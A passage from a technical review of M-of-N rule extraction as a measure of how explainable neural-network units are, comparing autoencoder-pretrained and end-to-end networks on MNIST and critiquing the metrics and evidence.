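rules. That is 325 for 25 inputs and 8,256 for 128. They add two trivial rules, one that always predicts "active" and one that always predicts "inactive". The number of candidates now grows with $n^2$ instead of exponentially, and since the list is complete before the search begins, a cluster of computers can test the rules in parallel.

### When the order of the weights is the right order

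Odense proves that the shortcut loses no accuracy in one special case, when the inputs are binary and the test set contains every combination of them exactly once. All inputs are then independent and have the same range, and the most accurate rule with N literals uses the N inputs with the largest weights.

The proof compares two rules that differ in only one literal. The first contains A where the second contains B, and A has the larger weight. The rules disagree only when exactly M − 1 of the shared literals are true and exactly one of A and B is true. Each such input has a partner that differs only in having the truth values of A and B swapped. Call the input with A true $u$ and its partner $v$. The first rule predicts "active" for $u$ and "inactive" for $v$, and the second rule predicts the reverse.

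The weighted sum is larger for $u$ than for $v$ because A has the larger weight. If the unit is active for both inputs or for neither, each rule makes one mistake. If the unit is active for only one input, that input must be $u$, so the first rule is right on both inputs and the second is wrong on both. Replacing B with A therefore never increases the error, and repeating this replacement leads to the largest weights.

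The argument holds only if $u$ and $v$ are equally common, which they may not be when inputs are correlated. Suppose a unit has weights 4, 3 and 2 and is active when the sum reaches 8, so all three inputs must be on. Suppose also that the first two inputs always agree, as neighbouring pixels often do. The rule "both the first and the third" is then exact, but the search never tries it, because the second input has a larger weight than the third. With two literals, the search can use only the first and second inputs, which give the wrong answer in a quarter of cases if the four remaining combinations are equally common. It therefore needs all three literals for an exact rule, which makes the unit look more complex than it is.

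Images contain many such correlations, and Odense says he can't determine analytically how much they matter, because that depends on the data and on how training distributes the weights. This complicates comparisons of training methods, because if an autoencoder's units are more strongly or more weakly correlated with each other than those of a network trained on labels, the search may come closer to the best rule in one network than in the other.

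Weight size is also a questionable guide in layers that receive their input from ReLU units. Rescaling a ReLU unit and adjusting its outgoing weights to match leaves the network's output unchanged but can move the unit's literal up or down the order. Tanh units don't allow this because their output range is fixed.

### Scoring a rule

The rule error is the share of test inputs $I$ on which the rule and the network disagree about whether the unit is active:

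$$E(R) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x \in I} |R(x) - N(x)|.$$

$R(x)$ is 1 if the rule predicts "active" and 0 otherwise, and $N(x)$ is 1 if the unit is above its threshold. The rule error includes both false alarms and misses. If it included only false alarms, a rule that never predicted "active" would have a perfect score. The fidelity is one minus the rule error.

Even a trivial rule can have a low error. If a unit is above its threshold for 5% of the inputs, the rule "never active" has an error of only 5%. The error of the best rule with zero complexity is therefore a useful baseline for measuring the improvement from longer rules.

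For the complexity, Odense and d'Avila Garcez write the rule out in full as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a set of literals joined by "and". There are $\binom{N}{M}$ ways to choose M literals out of N, and each alternative contains M literals, so the written-out rule has $M\binom{N}{M}$ of them. Because these numbers grow very fast, the score takes a logarithm, and it divides by the logarithm of the longest M-of-N rule possible for a unit with $n$ inputs:

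$$C(R) = \frac{\log\left(M\binom{N}{M}\right)}{\log\left(m\binom{n}{m}\right)}, \qquad m = \left\lceil \tfrac{n+1}{2} \right\rceil.$$

The brackets around the fraction mean rounding up. The score runs from 0, for a rule with a single literal, to 1, and the trivial rules also count as 0. (The review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) uses "complexity" for something else, namely how the running time of an extraction method grows.)

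The search returns the rule with the lowest value of

$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much error one would accept for a simpler rule. With $\beta = 0$ only the error counts. With a very large $\beta$ the winner is a single literal or a trivial rule.

### A unit with 25 inputs

The Fashion-MNIST unit, which looks at 25 pixels, shows the trade-off. Its 3-of-6 rule written out has $3 \times \binom{6}{3} = 3 \times 20 = 60$ literals. The longest possible rule for 25 inputs is 13-of-25, with $13 \times 5{,}200{,}300 = 67{,}603{,}900$ literals. The rule complexity is therefore

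$$\frac{\ln 60}{\ln 67{,}603{,}900} = \frac{4.094}{18.029} = 0.227.$$

As $\beta$ grows, the search returns four different rules in turn. The errors and complexities below are Odense's, and the ranges of $\beta$ follow from them.

| Rule | Literals written out | Rule complexity | Rule error | Lowest loss of the four when β is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 60 | 0.227 | 0.061 | below 0.18 |
| 2-of-4 | 12 | 0.138 | 0.077 | 0.18 to 0.59 |
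| 2-of-3 | 6 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.59 to 2.3 |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 0.330 | above 2.3 |

Going from one pixel to three cuts the error from 33% to 10%. Adding another three pixels reduces it only to 6.1% and makes the written-out rule ten times longer, so three or four pixels are probably enough for this unit. The last row also shows that the unit is active for between 33% and 67% of the patches, since otherwise a trivial rule would have beaten the single pixel.

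Odense and d'Avila Garcez's second example is a different Fashion-MNIST unit, also with 25 inputs. Its most accurate rule is 5-of-13, which has 6,435 literals when written out and a complexity of 0.49. A mild penalty replaces it with a 3-of-4 rule that has 12 literals. They print the errors as 0.025% and 0.043%, but these must surely be fractions, 2.5% and 4.3%, because the smallest possible error above zero is 0.1% with the 1,000 examples they used for this data set.

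The explainability of a whole layer can be measured by repeating the rule search for its units at several values of $\beta$ and averaging the errors and complexities at each value. Plotting average error against average complexity gives a curve for the layer. If one network's curve lies below another's, its units are more explainable at every level of complexity. If the curves cross, which network is more explainable depends on how much complexity a reader will accept.

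### The same rule in different layers

The denominator of the complexity score depends on how many inputs the unit has, so identical rules get different scores in different layers. For a unit with 128 inputs, the logarithm of the longest possible rule is 90.2, and a 3-of-6 rule scores 4.094 / 90.2 = 0.045. In the digit network the results are:

| Layer | Inputs per unit | Score of a 3-of-6 rule |
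|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 9 | 0.635 |
| Second convolutional | 144 | 0.040 |
| Fully connected | 392 | 0.015 |
| Softmax | 128 | 0.045 |

A reader has the same amount to take in each time, six literals and the number three. Conversely, a score of 0.1 corresponds to about two written-out literals in the first layer and more than 8,000 in the softmax layer. The scores alone therefore don't show that the softmax layer has simpler rules than the first layer.

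The denominator also affects the search. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for a 3-of-6 rule is 0.064 in the first layer, equivalent to 6.4 percentage points of error, but 0.0045 in the softmax layer. The same $\beta$ therefore penalizes long rules much less in wide layers. Testing autoencoder pretraining requires comparing the same layer in two networks with the same architecture, and none of this affects that comparison because the denominator is identical.

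### A check against an optimal search

If the search often missed much better rules, its scores would depend on the search as much as on the network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore compared the search with CORELS, an algorithm that finds a provably optimal rule list. A rule list has the form "if A, predict active; otherwise, if B, predict inactive; otherwise predict active".

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) describes CORELS as a search that starts with an empty list and adds one rule at a time. For each partial list, CORELS calculates a lower bound on the loss of every list that begins with those rules. If the bound is higher than the loss of the best complete list so far, CORELS discards the partial list and all its extensions. Given enough time and memory, it finds an optimal list. The original paper, *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017),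 reports that CORELS generally finds the best list within seconds and, within about ten minutes, proves that it is optimal. At ten minutes per unit, a layer of 128 units would take about 21 hours for a single setting.

The comparison used small fully connected networks. One had layers of 16 and 8 units and rated used cars from a few attributes. Another had 100 units and predicted where in an *E. coli* bacterium a protein is found. A third had 25 units and predicted from 58 features whether a stretch of DNA is a promoter, a sequence that starts the reading of a gene. Each table cell gives fidelity, then complexity.

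| Layer | CORELS | M-of-N search |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, layer 1 | 93.4% at 0.124 | 90.3% at 0.131 |
| Cars, layer 1, simpler rules | 87.3% at 0.040 | 85.4% at 0.031 |
| Cars, layer 2 | 99.05% at 0.053 | 98.4% at 0.057 |
| *E. coli* | 91.6% at 0.165 | 89.4% at 0.132 |
| DNA promoter | ran out of memory | 89% at 0.239 |

Odense and d'Avila Garcez call their M-of-N rules only marginally worse than the CORELS lists, which is fair for fidelity. But in the first row, the M-of-N rules make almost 50% more mistakes (9.7% against 6.6%) at a slightly higher complexity. A difference of two or three points between two networks could therefore come from the search for rules rather than from the features.

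Speed is the reason for accepting this loss. The M-of-N search took about a second on the cars and *E. coli* networks. CORELS was often as fast, but it needed half an hour for the simpler rules in the first cars layer when each condition could combine two literals. On the DNA network it ran out of memory, while the M-of-N search finished in 700 seconds. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) gives an upper limit of $2^{\ell}\,t^{\ell-1}$ on the number of partial lists CORELS may have to visit, for lists of up to $\ell$ rules, $t$ candidate conditions and two possible predictions. With 100 conditions and five rules, that is 3.2 billion. CORELS's bounds normally eliminate most of these lists, but evidently not enough of them on the DNA network.

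The benchmark has some gaps. CORELS minimizes its own loss, which is the error plus a penalty for longer rule lists (*Fairwashing*, 2019). This penalty differs from the logarithmic score $C(R)$, although Odense describes the two as identical, so another list might balance error and $C(R)$ better. CORELS also takes the literals as given, so it can't reveal a badly placed threshold. None of the three networks processes images, where correlated inputs should cause the most trouble for the weight ordering.

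### Does a short rule mean an understandable one?

The length of a rule written out in full is an odd measure of how much someone has to read. With 25 inputs, a 1-of-20 rule and a 2-of-5 rule both have 20 literals and a complexity of 0.166, but the reader has to look at twenty pixels for the first and only five for the second. A 3-of-6 rule counts as more complex than either, though most people would surely find it easier than a list of twenty pixels. The full version matters less if the reader only sees the short one. In a user study in *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), people needed less than half as long with one kind of rule as with two older kinds, which the paper attributes partly to a more concise notation. The models that used the newer kind were also smaller, so it is hard to tell how much the notation contributed.

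*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists other measures, such as the number of different attributes, the number of rules, the overlap between rules and the length of the longest rule, and notes that nobody has fully investigated how these affect understanding.

The most careful experiment is by Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people online and gave them rules about which foods or medicines suited fictional aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or say whether a change to the input would change the answer. After the researchers excluded those who failed the practice questions, 367 remained. Each extra line of rules added about one second to the response time, but the number of lines had no significant effect on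 how often people were right. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. People answered faster when a rule included a concept's definition than when it referred to the concept by name.

This gives some support to measuring length, since longer explanations did slow people down. But it suggests that $C(R)$ leaves out the larger source of difficulty, which is new concepts. $C(R)$ counts a literal about another unit the same as a literal about a pixel, even though only the first introduces a concept that needs explaining. For the same reason, the scores of a network's second layer don't reflect how easy its first-layer units are to recognise.

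Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) question the preference for short rules in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people on rules from four subject areas and found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules. In two of the areas, people preferred longer ones. However, they measured plausibility, or how readily someone accepts a rule as an explanation. They distinguish this from comprehensibility, which they define by how few mistakes a person makes when applying a rule to new cases, and from agreement with what the person already knows.

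Comprehensibility is the more relevant of these for hidden units. A person who finds a long rule convincing may be wrong about the network, and for most units there is no prior knowledge to compare a rule with. A direct test of comprehensibility would be to give people the rules for units from both kinds of network and count their mistakes in predicting when each unit is active. Odense and d'Avila Garcez didn't run such a test, so their complexity score is an indirect measure of comprehensibility.

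## What did the direct comparison find?

In Odense and d'Avila Garcez's experiment, the autoencoder's hidden units mostly needed shorter rules than the hidden units of the ReLU network trained end-to-end. But the search found no accurate rule of any length for the softmax layer on top of the autoencoder's hidden units, while the softmax layers of the end-to-end networks had short rules that were nearly always right.

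All three networks are copies of the digit network. Two learned end to end, one with ReLU and one with tanh in the convolutional layers. The third uses ReLU, and only its softmax layer learned from labels. Its hidden features stayed frozen, so they show what reconstruction produces without fine-tuning.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez searched for rules using 5,000 test images. They repeated the search with different values of β, the weight on rule complexity, and plotted average error against average complexity for every layer. The paper's caption mistakenly describes both end-to-end networks in these plots as ReLU networks. The text of both the paper and Odense's thesis shows that the middle plot is for a tanh network, and the thesis labels it that way.

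### The hidden layers

Changing ReLU to tanh had a large effect by itself. In each layer, the lowest error that any rule reached was about the same in both end-to-end networks, but the tanh network's rules could be made much shorter before the error rose. This held for both convolutional layers and for the 128 fully connected units, which are linear in both networks. The fully connected units were much harder to explain than the convolutional ones in both networks.

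Pretraining helped as well. In the second convolutional layer, the autoencoder's rules had a lower error than the ReLU network's at every level of complexity. Its fully connected layer was the most explainable of the three, and its first layer was slightly more explainable than its second. Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe the advantage over ReLU in words and quote figures only for the comparison with tanh:

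| Network | Rule complexity | Rule error | A rule with about that complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.144 | 6.1% | 10-of-20 |
| Tanh | 0.18 | 6.6% | 13-of-25 |
| Autoencoder | 0.053 | 9.6% | 4-of-8 |
| Tanh | 0.048 | 8.4% | 4-of-7 |

The autoencoder's rules are shorter and more accurate than the tanh network's at medium complexity, but the reverse is true at low complexity. Neither network is therefore more explainable at every level of complexity, and the tanh network, which had no pretraining, is the better choice for rules with seven or eight conditions. Odense and d'Avila Garcez call the autoencoder's features "in general more explainable" than those of both other networks, which seems fair for ReLU but too generous for tanh.

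### How long the rules are

The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the figures describe the second convolutional layer, where each unit has 144 inputs. The paper doesn't specify which layer they come from, but the sentence just before them is about the second layer.

The logarithm of the length of the longest possible rule for 144 inputs is 101.4, so a complexity of 0.144 corresponds to $e^{0.144 \times 101.4}$, or about 2.2 million written-out literals. A 10-of-20 rule comes close, with 1.85 million. Other rules with the same score list more inputs and require fewer of them, such as 5-of-37, but none lists fewer than about 20. A 10-of-20 rule is hardly a simple explanation, since applying it means checking twenty conditions about first-layer units at particular positions, counting how many hold, and accepting a wrong answer about one time in sixteen.

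A complexity of 0.144 would mean only two or three literals if the figures came from the first layer, but at least 55 if they came from the fully connected layer. The figures are averages over units, so individual rules may be much shorter or longer.

The autoencoder's best result was in its fully connected layer, where the error rose significantly only when the average complexity fell below 0.08. By the same conversion, that is a rule with about 30 literals for a unit with 392 inputs. This layer is more explainable than its counterparts, but a person would still struggle to read its rules. Odense concludes that generally only the final softmax layer has rules that are both simple and accurate.

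Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that the fully connected layer is hard to describe with rules because it has so many inputs. Many of them have too little effect individually to be included in a rule, but their combined effect is noticeable. They add that a more thorough search might find better rules.

### Short rules in the last layer

The softmax layer of a network trained end-to-end is much easier to explain. After seeing this on MNIST, Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained two more convolutional networks, one on Fashion-MNIST and one on the Olivetti faces, a small set of photographs of 40 people. The table shows the fidelity of the rules without a penalty on length and with a mild one:

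| Data set | Inputs per softmax unit | Fidelity, β = 0 | Fidelity and complexity, β = 0.1 | Fewest inputs in a rule of that complexity | Fidelity of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 256 | 100% | 99.9% at 0.024 | about 6 | 97.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 99.6% | 98.7% at 0.06 | about 8 | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 99.3% | 98.8% at 0.06 | about 60 | 90% |

The last two columns follow from the paper's definitions but do not appear in it. The final column gives the fidelity of a rule that always predicts "inactive", assuming that each softmax unit's threshold separates its own class from the rest. With ten classes, exactly one of the ten rules is wrong on each image, so their average error is 10%.

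The MNIST rules do well against this baseline, reducing the error from 10% to 1.3% with about 8 of the 128 units. The Fashion-MNIST rules have the same complexity score but need at least 60 units because the layer is much wider, so they are hardly compact. The rules for the faces were the shortest, but that network had little data, and the researchers evaluated the rules on the entire data set.

Under one of Odense's face rules, the network recognises person 32 if at least three of five conditions hold: units 71 and 154 are above their thresholds, and units 228, 238 and 246 are below theirs. The rule agreed with the network on every image. He applied LIME to each of the five units to find out what it responds to. The maps often highlighted the person's shoulders and, for unit 154, also the jaw and the area around the eyes. He thinks rule extraction should be used this way in deep networks,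 with a rule at the top and pictures for the units below.

Odense found the same pattern in three small fully connected networks. With β = 0.1, the fidelity was 99.7% for the network that rates used cars, 96.5% for the one that locates proteins and 96.4% for the one that recognises promoters. All of these networks learned from labels.

Some of the published figures for the last layer can't be right. Both the paper and the thesis give an average error of "0.013%" at an average complexity of 0.087. This must be the fraction 0.013, or 1.3%, because the search returns the most accurate rules it can find when β = 0, and on MNIST those had an error of 0.4%. A penalty on length can't have lowered the error below that. The complexity of the most accurate MNIST rules is also uncertain. It is 0.7 in the table of final-layer results, equivalent to at least 89 units, but in a test with manipulated images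 the most complex rules average 0.165, which requires only about 20 units.

In that test, Odense and d'Avila Garcez took 1,000 digit images with small changes designed to make the network misclassify them. They replaced the softmax layer with the most complex rules, which classified 376 of the images correctly. They present this as a sign that rules may be more robust. It also means the rules disagreed with the network on at least 37.6% of these images, so a fidelity of about 99% on ordinary test images doesn't guarantee that the rules describe the network on unusual ones.

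### The autoencoder's last layer

For the softmax layer on top of the autoencoder, the search found no accurate rules at any complexity. The paper's abstract, however, includes autoencoders among the networks whose softmax layer is "highly explainable". The paper contains only one autoencoder, and according to the results section, its softmax layer was the exception. The thesis repeats that result, so the abstract is almost certainly wrong.

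Odense concludes that the explainable final layer is mainly a product of the learning algorithm, since it appeared on every data set but disappeared when he changed the training procedure. The evidence that it disappears comes from only one network. Still, the result fits how the third network learned, because its 128 units were learned before the classifier was added, and the classifier had to use them as they were.

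A preliminary test in the thesis suggests why the autoencoder's softmax layer was hard to explain. Odense replaced the units of a hidden layer with their principal components, which are uncorrelated mixtures of the units, and used these as the inputs to the rules. The autoencoder's softmax layer became much more explainable, while those of the end-to-end networks became unexplainable, with curves like the autoencoder's original curve. The other layers hardly changed. He gives no figures and calls the results intriguing but inconclusive.

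Switching to principal components loses no information, since one can recover the units from them. If the result holds up, the autoencoder's classifier does follow fairly simple logic, but that logic uses directions that don't line up with single units. One would expect this from a linear layer trained on reconstruction, because rotating its code leaves the reconstruction error unchanged.

Part of the swap could be an artefact of scale, however. Odense says that his search becomes optimal when it uses principal components, but his proof requires inputs that are independent and have the same range. Principal components are only uncorrelated, and their ranges usually differ widely. The search puts the inputs with the largest weights first, so a component that barely varies could come near the top just because its weight is large. Rescaling all the components to the same spread and running the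 search again could test this.

The last layer's failure affects the overall comparison. Readers have a slight reason to choose the autoencoder over the ReLU network if they want to know what the hidden units respond to, but a much stronger reason to choose an end-to-end network if they want to know why an image was called a 7, because a rule with about eight conditions can usually explain that network's decision.

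### Was it the pretraining?

The two ReLU networks differ only in their training, but the tanh network shows how much the activation function can also move the curves. A complete experiment would train both ReLU and tanh networks each way, but this one has no tanh autoencoder. Adding one would show whether the improvements from tanh and from autoencoder training add up. They might not if reconstruction mostly fixes a weakness of ReLU units that tanh units don't have.

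Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that tanh helps because it saturates, meaning that it maps large positive sums close to 1 and large negative sums close to −1. A unit would then have fewer "marginally relevant" inputs. This makes sense for the second and third layers, whose inputs are tanh outputs. If those inputs are nearly always close to one of two values, treating them as true or false loses little information.

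It can't be the full explanation, because the first layer improved too, and its inputs are pixels in both networks. If a first-layer unit has a weighted sum $s$, then $\tanh(s)$ is above a given threshold exactly when $s$ is above a corresponding threshold, and for positive sums the same is true of ReLU. Two units with the same weights and equivalent thresholds would therefore have identical rules, so the improvement in the first layer must come from different weights or different thresholds. Tanh allows more thresholds, since ReLU turns all negative sums into zero, which makes them indistinguishable.

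Other research confirms that the activation function affects what a network learns. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) compared tanh and ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, by measuring how closely similarities between hidden activations matched those between inputs or between target outputs. Symmetric saturation, as in tanh, strongly pushed the similarities between hidden activations towards those between targets. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) built tanh-like functions around arbitrarily chosen directions and found that the activations aligned with those directions. By the same logic, ordinary tanh should favour directions that correspond to single units, because it acts on each unit separately. But ReLU also acts on each unit separately, so this doesn't explain why tanh did better.

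The closest parallel is *Bern2Edge* (2026), which extracts rules from networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, a family of smooth curves. On a data set of telescope readings, the rule sets were compact (24 to 46 rules) even when the network was trained from scratch rather than to imitate a larger one. The paper attributes this mainly to the shape of the activation function. Here again, the activation function seems to matter more for rule length than the training method, although the data are not images and the alternative training method was not an autoencoder.

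Tanh may also have made the search work better, because rescaling can't change the order of the inputs as it can with ReLU units. Differences in scale could also affect the comparison between the autoencoder and the ReLU network, since reconstruction and classification may produce units with different scales. Ordering the inputs by weight times typical variation, rather than by weight alone, would remove the problem. The first layer doesn't have this problem because its inputs are pixels, so a clear advantage for the autoencoder there would be the most convincing evidence.

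### One run, eight units

Odense and d'Avila Garcez report one network of each kind, with no repeated runs or measure of spread. The second convolutional layer has only eight units. At medium complexity, the autoencoder's average error is half a percentage point lower than the tanh network's. One unit could produce this gap if its rule's error were four points lower. At low complexity, the tanh network's average error is 1.2 points lower, or just under ten points in total across the eight units, which two or three units could account for.

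Both gaps are also smaller than the two or three points by which the search often fell short of CORELS on small networks. The advantage over ReLU is probably more reliable because it appeared at every level of complexity, but the points on a curve come from the same eight units, so they are not independent evidence. Retraining each network ten times from different random starts would show how much the curves vary by chance.

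The rules' scores are also slightly biased because, in the worked examples, the search picks the best of many rules on a set of images and then reports that rule's error on the same images. A unit with 144 inputs has 10,440 candidate rules, and some will do well partly by luck. The bias probably affects all three networks about equally, but it could be as large as the half-point gap. Scoring the chosen rules on the unused half of the MNIST test set, another 5,000 images, would eliminate it.

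### What kind of autoencoder was it?

Neither work describes the autoencoder in detail. The text says only that it trained the first three layers without labels. In an early chapter, Odense defines an autoencoder as a network with a single hidden layer and mentions it as an alternative for layer-by-layer pretraining. Later he calls the network "the deep autoencoder", which sounds more like joint training. He doesn't mention noise, a sparsity penalty or any other safeguard against copying the input.

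The measure favours units that copy their input. A first-layer unit that copies the image is active exactly when the centre pixel of its window is above the threshold, so a one-literal rule describes it with no error and a complexity of 0. A second-layer unit that copies one of the 16 maps below it gets the same perfect score. An autoencoder that had only learned to pass its input along would therefore look extremely explainable.

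The autoencoder in this experiment can't have learned only perfect copies, since those would not need rules with 20 literals, or even eight. But some units may have been partial copies, with one large weight and several small ones, and a few of those would pull the average down. Publishing the filters would settle this for the first layer. For the second, one could report the share of each unit's total weight on its largest input, or repeat the experiment with a denoising autoencoder, which can't lower its error by copying.

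Odense and d'Avila Garcez also don't report the classification accuracy of any of the three networks. The autoencoder's features may be simpler because they are less useful for recognising digits. A useful control would be a network whose first three layers keep their random starting weights while only the softmax layer is trained. If its hidden units had rules as short as the autoencoder's, we could infer little from the short rules about what a network learns from reconstruction.

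### Rarely active units look explainable

The most serious doubt concerns the rule error itself, because the trivial rule "never" is nearly always right about a unit that is rarely active. Suppose every unit in layer A is active on half of the inputs, and a rule with eight literals predicts each unit's activity with an error of 9%. In layer B, every unit is active on 5% of the inputs, and no rule does better than "never", which has an error of 5%. Layer B has the lower error and a complexity of 0, but its rules don't explain anything.

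One can correct for this by asking how much of the trivial rule's error a rule removes. If a unit is active on a share $p$ of the inputs, the better of the two trivial rules has an error of $\min(p, 1-p)$, so the corrected score is

$$1 - \frac{E(R)}{\min(p,\,1-p)}.$$

Layer A scores 1 − 0.09/0.5 = 82%, and layer B scores 0.

A few uneven thresholds can distort a comparison. If two of the eight units in layer A were active on 5% of the inputs instead of half, and the best rule for them were "never active", the layer's average error would fall from 9% to 8%. That drop is twice the gap between the autoencoder and the tanh network at medium complexity, even though the two units would have become harder to explain.

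Odense and d'Avila Garcez don't report how often the units in the MNIST experiment are active, and the quoted errors are low enough for this to matter. An eight-literal rule with an error of 9.6% would be respectable if the autoencoder's second-layer units were active on half of the images, but if they were active on about 10% on average, it would be almost no better than always predicting that a unit is inactive. The two example units from Fashion-MNIST are somewhat reassuring, though they come from a different network, which was trained on labels. One is active on at least a third of the inputs. The other's best single-literal rule had an error of 13% (the paper prints "0.13%"), so by the same reasoning it must be active on at least 13%.

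The method's choice of thresholds could make this worse for the autoencoder in particular. It picks the threshold with the highest information gain about the network's predicted label. A unit trained on labels is likely to have a threshold that separates some digits from others, and so divides the images fairly evenly. A unit trained on reconstruction may be only weakly related to the label. The information gain is then small at every threshold, and the highest value could be at almost any of them, including one that the unit rarely exceeds. For a convolutional unit, the method also chooses the position in the image by information gain, so the rules for two networks may describe different parts of the image.

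*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found the same weakness in a related setting, where a unit is explained by a concept such as "dog". It tested whether various scores drop, as they should, when a concept is missing some of its correct labels or has extra wrong ones. Plain accuracy, which corresponds to one minus the rule error, did poorly in both tests. This is because most inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, and these inputs largely determine the score.

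Balanced accuracy, the obvious fix, failed the test with extra labels. It averages the success rates on active and inactive inputs. Suppose a unit is active on 50 of 1,000 inputs, and a rule correctly predicts all 50 but also wrongly predicts "active" for 95 others. The rule is right on 100% of the active inputs and 90% of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 95%, even though about two-thirds of its "active" predictions are wrong.

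The safest option would therefore be to publish how often each unit is active and how many misses and false alarms its rule produces. A simpler check would be to set every threshold at the median, so that each unit is active on half of the images and the rule "never" has an error of 50%. This is not possible for ReLU units that are zero on most images, but it would work for the 128 linear units, where the autoencoder had its clearest advantage.

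### What happened next

Odense and d'Avila Garcez presented the comparison as a talk at a 2019 workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Nobody appears to have published a replication as of October 2026, and later research on rules for convolutional networks mostly took a different approach.

D'Avila Garcez moved to a different method. *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, d'Avila Garcez and Townsend, 2022) describes the layer-wise search as theoretically sound but potentially inefficient for large networks, and instead applies a method called ERIC to the last convolutional layer. ERIC counts a unit as true for an image if the unit's total activation is above its average over the training images, then fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from these truth values. For a network that distinguishes male from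 female faces, rules with at most three literals matched the network's answer on 91.1% of the images. The two classes were equally common, so a constant answer would have matched on about half.

Ngan and colleagues repeated their training with several random seeds, which the MNIST experiment did not do, but none of their networks was an autoencoder. They trained on labels and added a penalty that makes each class depend on a few units that respond rarely but strongly. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), this kind of training often makes rule sets more than 60% smaller without reducing classification accuracy or fidelity. These rules predict the class rather than a hidden unit's activity, so rarely active units don't automatically make the rules look better. Like the tanh result, this is a way to shorten rules without giving up end-to-end training.

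Repeating the original comparison would take little compute by current standards. Each network has 162 units, including the ten in the softmax layer, and the search considers about ten million rules across all of them. A rule's error and complexity don't depend on β, so scoring each rule once is enough to draw the whole curve.

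## What does learning by reconstruction cost in accuracy?

Without accuracy figures for the three MNIST networks, we have to estimate from other experiments how much accuracy is lost with the autoencoder's simpler features. Frozen autoencoder features usually classify less accurately than the same features after fine-tuning, sometimes by a wide margin. A fine-tuned network can be less accurate than one trained end-to-end or much more accurate, depending largely on how scarce the labels are.

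### A large feature that is useless for the label

Suppose each image consists of just two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is the brightness of the background, measured from its average. It has a variance of 9 and nothing to do with the label. The second, $x_2$, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classes are equally common, so its variance is 1. An autoencoder with a single linear unit has to squeeze both numbers into one:

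$$h = x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta.$$

The angle $\theta$ sets the mixture. If the decoder reuses the encoder's weights, the average reconstruction error is the total variance minus the variance that the code retains:

$$10 - (9\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = 1 + 8\sin^2\theta.$$

The reconstruction error is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where the code is the brightness alone and a classifier that sees only the code can do no better than guess. At 90 degrees the code is the label itself, so the classifier is always right, but the error is nine times as large. A compromise at 45 degrees doesn't help much. The error is 5, and if the brightness follows a bell curve, the classifier is right only 63% of the time because variation in brightness still obscures the label.

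A second unit would solve the problem, since the code could then hold both numbers. A code may lose information about the label when it has too few units to hold that information alongside stronger sources of variation. Photographs have many such sources, including lighting and background.

Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, make the same argument about a one-unit linear network and then test it on Fashion-MNIST. They trained a small convolutional classifier, froze it, and trained a decoder to reconstruct each picture from the ten numbers in the classifier's last layer. For comparison, they trained an autoencoder with the same architecture. Reconstructions from the classifier had an error of 28.6, against 8.5 for the autoencoder. Handbags reconstructed from the classifier, for example, lost their exact shade of grey and looked like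 a standard handbag. But new classifiers reached 89% accuracy when trained on the classifier's reconstructions and 83% when trained on the autoencoder's.

Four layers further down, the difference almost disappeared (87.8% against 87.5%). The two kinds of training may therefore require similar features in early layers and conflict mainly near the top, where the code is narrow.

### What happens with photographs

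In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) looked for the same conflict in real images. They computed the principal components of TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs, and made two filtered versions of it. One kept only the strongest components, which account for 90% of the pixel variance. The other kept only the weakest, which account for 20%, so the two overlap slightly. They then trained a new classifier on each version. It reached 45% accuracy on the strong components and 55% on the weak ones.

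This result is about pixels, and an autoencoder with a large enough code can keep the weak components too. But Balestriero and LeCun also followed several autoencoders during training, including a convolutional one, and found that they learned the strong components first and the weak ones far more slowly. An autoencoder can therefore produce reconstructions that look good long before it has learned the details a classifier needs.

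How much reconstruction conflicts with classification depends heavily on the images. Balestriero and LeCun measured this by calculating how well a linear classifier could do with only the first $K$ principal components. More classes, higher resolution and busy backgrounds all made the conflict worse. For images without a background, reconstruction and classification agreed well even when $K$ was only 20% of the number of pixels. The digit network has 128 fully connected units, equal to 16% of its 784 input pixels, and MNIST digits have a plain background, so its loss of accuracy may have been modest. The loss may not be as small on photographs.

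Another of their experiments shows that reconstruction error is a poor guide to classification accuracy. They trained pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the photograph collection ImageNet. The autoencoders in each pair were identical except that one had a linear classifier attached to its code during training, so the labels could influence the code. Both reconstructed training and test images equally well, yet for the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The autoencoder could learn features useful for classification with almost no increase in reconstruction error, but minimizing that error did not ensure that it learned them.

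### Does a better reconstruction mean better features?

Alberti, Seuret and colleagues had already asked this about stacked convolutional autoencoders in *A Pitfall of Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2017). They built ten with different settings, each with at most about 4,000 parameters. They then used each one's features to classify digits, objects and the pixels of historical manuscripts, with both a linear classifier and a small network of three fully connected layers. On one manuscript, the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error did not give the most accurate linear classifier. They conclude that reconstruction quality and classification accuracy are uncorrelated.

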